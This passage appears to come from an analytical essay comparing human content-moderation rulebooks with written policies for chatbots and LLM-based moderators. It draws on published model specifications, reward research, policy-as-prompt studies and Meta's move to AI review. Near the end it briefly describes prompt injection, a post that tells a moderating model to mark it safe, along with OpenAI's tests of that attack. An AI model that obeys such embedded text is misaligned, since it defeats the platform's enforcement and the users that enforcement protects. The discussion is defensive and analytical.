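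Section 230, a US federal statute, has long shielded platforms from liability for hosting what other people post. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state therefore sued over Meta's own design choices and statements. A chatbot's answer is much harder to describe as someone else's post.

The distinction also affects drafting, because many moderation defaults exist to protect a speaker. That reason may no longer apply when a company copies such a default into a chatbot's instructions.

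| Default for users' posts | Reason for it | For a chatbot's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a post up if its meaning is unclear | Removal silences somebody who may have done nothing wrong | The chatbot can ask what the user wants, or choose clearer words |
| Don't guess at intent | Reviewers see one post and little else | The chatbot often has the whole conversation |
| Keep some rule-breaking posts because they are newsworthy | The public should know what a politician said | The chatbot can report the remark without endorsing it |
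| Let people use slurs about themselves | Groups reclaim words that others used against them | The chatbot belongs to no such group |

Facebook left up attacks on "female drivers" in 2017 partly because it allowed speech by default. Wrongly removing one of those posts would have harmed the person who wrote it. But if an assistant declines to write an insult about female drivers, the user can still write one. The usual argument for tolerating demeaning speech, that people must be free to say it, is not a reason for a company to have its own product write it.

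A chatbot should not refuse whenever it is in doubt. A refusal removes no one's speech, but it can leave a frightened patient without information. The chatbot's part in producing a text also varies. A novelist who asks for a bigoted character's dialogue, or a user who wants an insulting letter translated, supplies much of the purpose and sometimes all of the content.

The entry on race could have made use of that difference. A student preparing to rebut racist claims about intelligence needs to know what those claims are. A criterion could allow an answer but require it to attribute the claims to the people who make them and give the main evidence against them. The sample answer Meta marked acceptable would fail, because it made the claim in the assistant's own voice.

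### How OpenAI and Anthropic connect public text to training

OpenAI publishes its behavior specification, the Model Spec, so anyone can read its rules and object to them. OpenAI first released it in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Like Meta's standards, it combines general instructions with sample prompts, good and bad answers, and comments on the difference. It also ranks its instructions, so a developer building on the model can change some defaults but not the firmest rules. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18, which tell the model to avoid immersive romantic roleplay with teenagers even when it isn't graphic.

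OpenAI originally planned to use the Model Spec as guidance for researchers and the people who rate answers. In February 2025 it said that the public version might not include every detail but was fully consistent with how it intended its models to behave. Outsiders cannot check this claim without the missing details. Platforms make a similar promise about their Community Standards.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies much more on judgement. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on sexual material involving children, but mostly explains values and reasons. Anthropic's model Claude uses the text to help produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. The company also has more specific guidelines and says the constitution prevails if they conflict, which settles a question that Meta's defence left open.

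Anthropic's argument against relying on narrow rules has no real equivalent in moderation. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Applying a silly rule doesn't usually change a moderator's character. The worry about models is reasonable, but criteria are still needed because a person or a program has to decide whether one answer shows better judgement than another, and "good judgement" is an open standard.

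Only parts of the instructions for people who rate chatbot answers have become public. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) includes extracts from the guidance OpenAI gave about 40 contractors. When helpfulness conflicted with truth or safety, the contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

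In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on leaked guidelines for contractors who rate the responses of Google's Gemini model. The contractors had previously been able to skip prompts outside their expertise. The new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the relevant knowledge. If only the rating reaches the training data, and nobody reads the note, a guess about a rare heart condition can't be distinguished from a cardiologist's opinion.

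### Turning written rules into a reward

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's method of turning a policy directly into training scores. It also describes a problem that Facebook's trainers would have recognised. When users mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Correcting such preferences meant collecting new ratings.

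The researchers instead broke the policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The system then multiplied each probability by a weight and added the result to a separate score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w1p1 + w2p2 + … + wnpn

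The researchers fitted the weights to examples of better and worse answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an apology has a weight of 1 and a judgemental tone a weight of −2. A polite refusal with a 0.9 probability of apologising and a 0.1 probability of sounding judgemental scores 0.7. A refusal that lectures the user, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, scores −0.7. The lecture would need a helpfulness score more than 1.4 points higher to beat the polite refusal. The weights also deal with the flirting chatbot's problem, because a large enough penalty outweighs the answer's popularity.

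The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combined safe behaviour with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human ratings. This is good evidence that a model can learn to follow written rules closely. But a developer can't judge from this score whether the policy was any good, because the policy determined which behaviour counted as correct, and the same method would have trained a model to follow Meta's entry on children just as efficiently.

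OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4, but its methods soon changed. In *Deliberative Alignment*, published that December, Guan and colleagues trained models to recall the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. A second model, given the policy, scored the answers. This method needs fewer handwritten statements but depends more on how a model interprets the policy's wording.

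### What the public can check

Readers can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's published texts with their models' answers. They can also study the statements in the 2024 paper and the criteria in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. For HealthBench, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria for marking answers in 5,000 medical conversations. A company can therefore publish that many criteria, at least for a test.

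The public knows far less about the criteria that developers use in training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a full current set, including the instructions for graders and the weight of each criterion. Readers of the Model Spec can learn that romantic roleplay with a teenager is wrong, but not how heavily training penalises it compared with an unnecessary apology. Meta's revised standards are not public either.

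In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, a post on the Reuters report, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep its standards confidential understandable but frustrating. He called such documents some of the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave. The entry on romantic talk with children would have been among the easiest to publish, since it contained no instructions that a malicious user could follow. Meta's lawyers, policy staff and engineers had approved the standards with that entry in them, and the company removed the entry in the same month that a reporter asked about it.

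## Giving the written policy to a language model

A platform can put its written rules into a language model's instructions, add a post, and ask whether the post breaks them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named this method after its use of the policy itself as the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The model doesn't get tired, but it also hasn't had the training sessions for moderators that explain what the rules are for.

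### From labelled posts to a prompt

In the older way of automating a rule, reviewers label thousands of posts under the policy, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier infers the rule from what the labelled violations have in common, without access to the policy itself. A classifier trained on Facebook's decisions before 2016 could have learned to delete the napalm photograph. Adding an exception to the policy would not have changed the classifier's decisions until reviewers had relabelled posts and engineers had retrained it.

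With policy-as-prompt, the company joins three pieces of text, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out as a formula:

prompt = task instruction + policy + content

The model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy, and the company acts if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose the model estimates a 0.7 probability that an angry post breaks a ban on threats. The company would remove the post if the threshold were 0.6 but not if it were 0.8. The threshold is therefore in effect part of the rule, although the policy users read doesn't include it.

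Somebody can change the rule by editing the prompt, which is much faster than retraining a classifier. But Palla and colleagues point out that this removes a safeguard. When hundreds of people label posts, one person's misunderstanding has little effect on the classifier, whereas a misleading sentence in a prompt can affect every decision.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built to take a policy and a text and return a decision with its reasoning. Anyone can download it, in either of two sizes. OpenAI had trained an internal predecessor by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. That training still required human labels, but they taught the model how to apply policies in general.

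In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged each text under several policies at once and got all of them right 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent for the general-purpose model it was built from. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one mistake on any policy makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on each of eight independent policies would get all eight right only 43 percent of the time.

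OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the written policy. Such reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16 percent of the total in some of OpenAI's product launches, so OpenAI often uses small classifiers to choose which texts the larger model should examine.

The model's written reasoning is useful for finding mistakes, but OpenAI warns that it can misstate the policy. So a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model applied the rule as written.

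### The same policy in different words

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's wording affects a model's classifications. Moderators at a large music platform helped them collect 2,115 text descriptions from users' playlist requests and label them under the platform's policies. The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, use each version to sort the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". They ran each version five times and compared the results with the labels.

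A version with headings and bullet points was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. A version that differed from the original mainly in punctuation was 78.90 percent accurate and a shorter one was 78.97 percent accurate, a difference well within chance. Yet the model answered differently about some of the same requests depending on which of these two versions it was given. A developer who compared only the averages would miss that the edit had changed how the platform treated some users' requests.

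Larger models were less sensitive to how the policy was written. But even with the most capable ones, a version written for human annotators was about five points more accurate on hate than the structured version, although overall accuracy was nearly the same.

Some of this sensitivity may come from changes in meaning. The original hate policy covered prompts that "incite violence or hatred", while the wordy version more broadly covered prompts with "the potential to incite or provoke" them. A careful human reviewer might also have judged some prompts differently under the two versions, although the researchers considered the differences minimal.

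They also started from a one-line description of each category and added detail in stages. The later descriptions of hate mentioned slurs, dehumanising statements and hate-group symbols. Accuracy rose on average, though not steadily in every category. This fits with the poor result for the wordy version, since extra words help when they settle another case but can hurt when they only restate the rule.

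### Reasons, detailed rules and past decisions

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, came close to testing public rules against internal guidance. They gave models different parts of the policy of Bluesky, a social network:

1. The labels and their definitions, 242 words in all.
2. The principles in the public guidelines, another 1,574 words.
3. Detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes, another 1,198 words.

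Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' instructions, so for the third part the researchers used the rules of Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of detailed guidance in general than for the value of Bluesky's own instructions.

The test set contained 4,000 real posts. Two of the researchers labelled each one and a third settled disagreements. The main measure was F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of violations that a system finds:

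F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models given only the labels flagged far more posts than the researchers had. Adding the public principles helped somewhat. The detailed rules helped every model, raising F1 by up to 25 percent and roughly halving the number of posts flagged. Much of the benefit probably came from the exceptions, since the definition of "rude" alone gives a model no basis for exempting friendly insults.

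The researchers also tried replacing the rules with past decisions. They gave the models ten examples chosen as typical of each label, plus ten safe posts. The table shows F1 on 1,000 random posts.

| System | All the written rules | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The last row is the same in both columns because Bluesky's system used neither prompt. Only 27 of the random posts were violations, so a few posts could change these scores noticeably. The average also doesn't show the trade-off between catching violations and wrongly flagging safe posts. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 violations but wrongly flagged about 15 safe posts, while Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none. A platform that removed everything Gemini flagged would catch far more violations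 than Bluesky's system did, but nearly half of its removals would be mistakes by the researchers' standard.

Examples gave the same result as the full rules, but they slowed Gemma from about 49 posts a minute to about ten and made the commercial models roughly three times as expensive to run.

Choosing the examples most similar to each new post, as Chen and Zhang did in their study of past cases, made the models much less accurate. The models flagged too many posts, especially as rude, probably because nearly all the examples were violations. A model given 90 similar posts, all marked as breaking a rule, will tend to mark the new one the same way. Some of the marks were also doubtful, since the researchers judged that about one in six of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. Adding a few well-chosen examples, with reasons, to a set of written rules might still improve it. The main comparison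 didn't test this, because it gave models either rules or examples.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) also found that a full policy document, researched and written by a language model, worked better than a bare definition or a handful of examples, at least for two small models. In a second test, on advertising, the model-written policy provided much of the benefit of an expert's in several subject areas. A company could therefore have one model write the rules and another apply them, and nobody would need to decide whether "female drivers" should be protected until a user complained.

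Gemma and another model, Qwen 3.5, were asked to cite the rules behind their decisions, and about 40 percent of Bluesky's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may be unnecessary, and others may cover posts that weren't in the sample. When the two models disagreed, they usually cited different rules. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, but their agreement was low (kappa of 0.27). Many of these disputes were about whether a post was rude or acceptable, the same kind of question that Dave Willner's forty students could not have settled.

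### Willner writes for a machine

Willner has since helped to build a small model that reads a policy and a text and answers 1 or 0 (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025, *CoPE*). The paper describes the rules that platforms write for front-line reviewers as "black and white codes", meant to leave as little as possible to judgement.

The team wanted a model that followed the policy it was given, even an unusual one, so they trained it on policies that contradicted each other. One might ban slight insults against many groups and another only violent threats against a few, so the same post would violate the first policy but not the second. A model that relied on a general notion of hate speech would misjudge many such posts.

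This works only if each policy has one clear answer for each post. To find unclear wording, the team used a method they call binocular labelling:

1. A person writes a policy.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
3. Another system labels the same posts under both versions.
4. People read only the posts whose labels differ, and revise the policy.
5. The team repeats this until the two sets of labels have an F1 above 0.9.

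Facebook discovered that its wording was unclear when reviewers in different countries disagreed. Willner's team could discover such problems with an afternoon of computing, before anyone had enforced the rule. But if the system makes the same mistake with both versions, the labels will match and nobody will look for the error.

The finished CoPE model scored 91 percent on hate speech, against 87 percent for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. On an outside set of posts, both scored 84 percent. CoPE scored only 73 percent on harassment. Most of the tests were in English and used the team's own policies and labels, which probably favoured CoPE.

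The team left out any rule that depended on whether a claim was true or what its writer intended. That was reasonable for an experiment, but Palla and colleagues warn that if platforms did the same, policy writers might come to prefer rules that a model applies easily over rules that suit their users. Facebook had already made this kind of compromise for human reviewers when it protected "handmade art" because reviewers could recognise it.

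Training a model on one fixed set of rules can make it worse at following a different set. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta had trained to spot unsafe chatbot conversations. Given Bluesky's full policy, it scored 0.24 on the random posts, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. A company using such a model may think it is enforcing the rules in the prompt when the model is still partly applying the rules it learned in training.

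### Meta's move away from outsourced reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools were built on large language models. Meta did not say in its announcement whether these models receive the Implementation Standards as a prompt, learn from reviewers' labels, or both.

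The early results were good on tasks that Meta chose. The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams had, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had caught. Reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80 percent. Most of these tasks depend on noticing patterns, such as a new login location followed by a changed password, and are quite different from deciding whether rats in a cartoon represent Serbs.

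In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to compare each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploy it only if it consistently did better than existing methods. People would still write the policies, train and check the systems, and make the most serious decisions, including final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. The Community Standards would stay the same.

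The change went faster than "the next few years" suggested. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the share would pass 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

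In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the result was "a mess". They complained that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get a mistake corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Layoffs had left what one employee called "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations.

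Both accounts can be true. An average can improve while decisions in Somali get worse, and Meta did not break its figure down by language. Even with a 13 percent lower error rate, the total number of mistakes would stay about the same if cheaper review led Meta to make 15 percent more decisions. The 13 percent figure also doesn't measure the problem with appeals that employees complained about.

### What a prompt leaves out

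In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that better models would not solve the main problem. Moderators discuss hard cases, users appeal, and a community's idea of what is acceptable changes as its members argue about it. None of this is in the text of the rules. A model also cannot take responsibility for a decision, so they conclude that models should only assist people or supplement their discussions.

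Their argument is strongest for communities that govern themselves. Volunteers on Reddit write their own rules and learn what the rules mean by applying them. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit cases on which moderators disagreed, describes how such disputes set precedents and reshape a community's norms. If a model decides a case in a second, moderators may never have the dispute. The study also found that models matched moderators' removals more consistently than their approvals, so posts that moderators had argued over and kept would be at particular risk of removal.

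The argument is weaker for front-line review at a company like Facebook. Replacing reviewers there removes less deliberation than Neumann and colleagues fear, because Facebook had already moved most of it to headquarters. A person can also be answerable for a system's decisions without making each one, but someone needs the time and authority to reverse them, which is hard to reconcile with skeleton teams.

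They also raise two technical objections that did not apply to human reviewers. The model's developer may have given it instructions that take priority over the platform's prompt. A post can also contain instructions, such as a line telling the model to mark it as safe. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its gpt-oss-safeguard models say a forbidden phrase. The attempt failed 51 percent of the time with the smaller model and 73 percent with the larger one. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it does not recommend these models, so the figures may not hold for moderation.

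Automation still has substantial benefits. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each post decides six a minute. Gemma is about eight times as fast with the full Bluesky policy, and CoPE takes less than a fifth of a second per post. A company can also test a new rule on last year's posts before adopting it, and people are spared from looking at crushed limbs all day. But a fault in an automated system spreads just as quickly. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed.

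### Which parts of the human rulebook to keep

Some features of the moderators' rulebooks compensated for people's limited time and memory, and a developer writing for a model can relax them. Others addressed the ambiguity of words, which is also a problem when a model applies the rules. The last column of the table separates what the experiments tested from what is only inferred from the moderators' experience.

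| Feature | Human limit behind it | Problem that remains with a model | Use for a model grader | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rules | Little time, limited memory | Padding can lower accuracy | Add detail that settles cases, and cut the rest | Tested |
| Observable features | Reviewers with different values | "Rude" has no single meaning | Keep | Partly tested |
| Question order | No time to answer every question | Some rules override others | Ask every question, and state which rule wins | Inference |
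| Worked examples | Matching is quicker than interpreting | Definitions leave borderline cases open | Keep a few contrasting ones, with reasons | Tested only as a replacement for rules |
| Local word lists | Nobody knows every dialect | Words change their meaning | Keep and date them | Inference |
| Audits | Tiredness and carelessness | The same misreading, repeated everywhere | Keep, and repeat after each edit | Tested for changes in wording |

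The evidence on policy length is more mixed than it appears in the table. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an unofficial guide to OpenAI's model, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, but the best results on Bluesky's posts came with much longer policies. The right length probably depends on the model, and a developer can find it by trying several lengths.

Observable features need a new justification when a language model applies the policy. Willner adopted them because reviewers disagreed about words like "racist", but a single model may apply that word to a million posts with almost perfect consistency. That consistency is no evidence that the word is clear, because nobody has compared the model's use of it with what the policy writer meant, and the next version of the model may apply it differently. Disagreement among human reviewers revealed vague wording, which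 may go unnoticed when a single model does the reviewing.

Word lists are also still useful, even though a large model may recognize more slang than any reviewer. "Tugeges" went from a listed slur to a common political insult in about a year. Training data from before the change would not include the new usage, but a dated entry in the prompt could supply it.

An AI developer can use binocular labelling to find hidden disagreements about a criterion. Suppose the criterion is "the answer gives a source for every statistic", and a model rewords it as "the answer attributes each numerical claim to a source". The developer grades 500 saved answers with both versions, and 30 answers get different marks. Several of those answers give the length of a bridge, which is a numerical claim but hardly a statistic. Others say that "most adults" own a phone, which is a statistic without a number. The criterion's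 owner decides whether each kind of claim needs a source, writes the decisions into the text and runs the comparison again.

People still need to check a random sample of the remaining 470 answers, because an answer that cites a nonexistent report may pass under both versions of the criterion.
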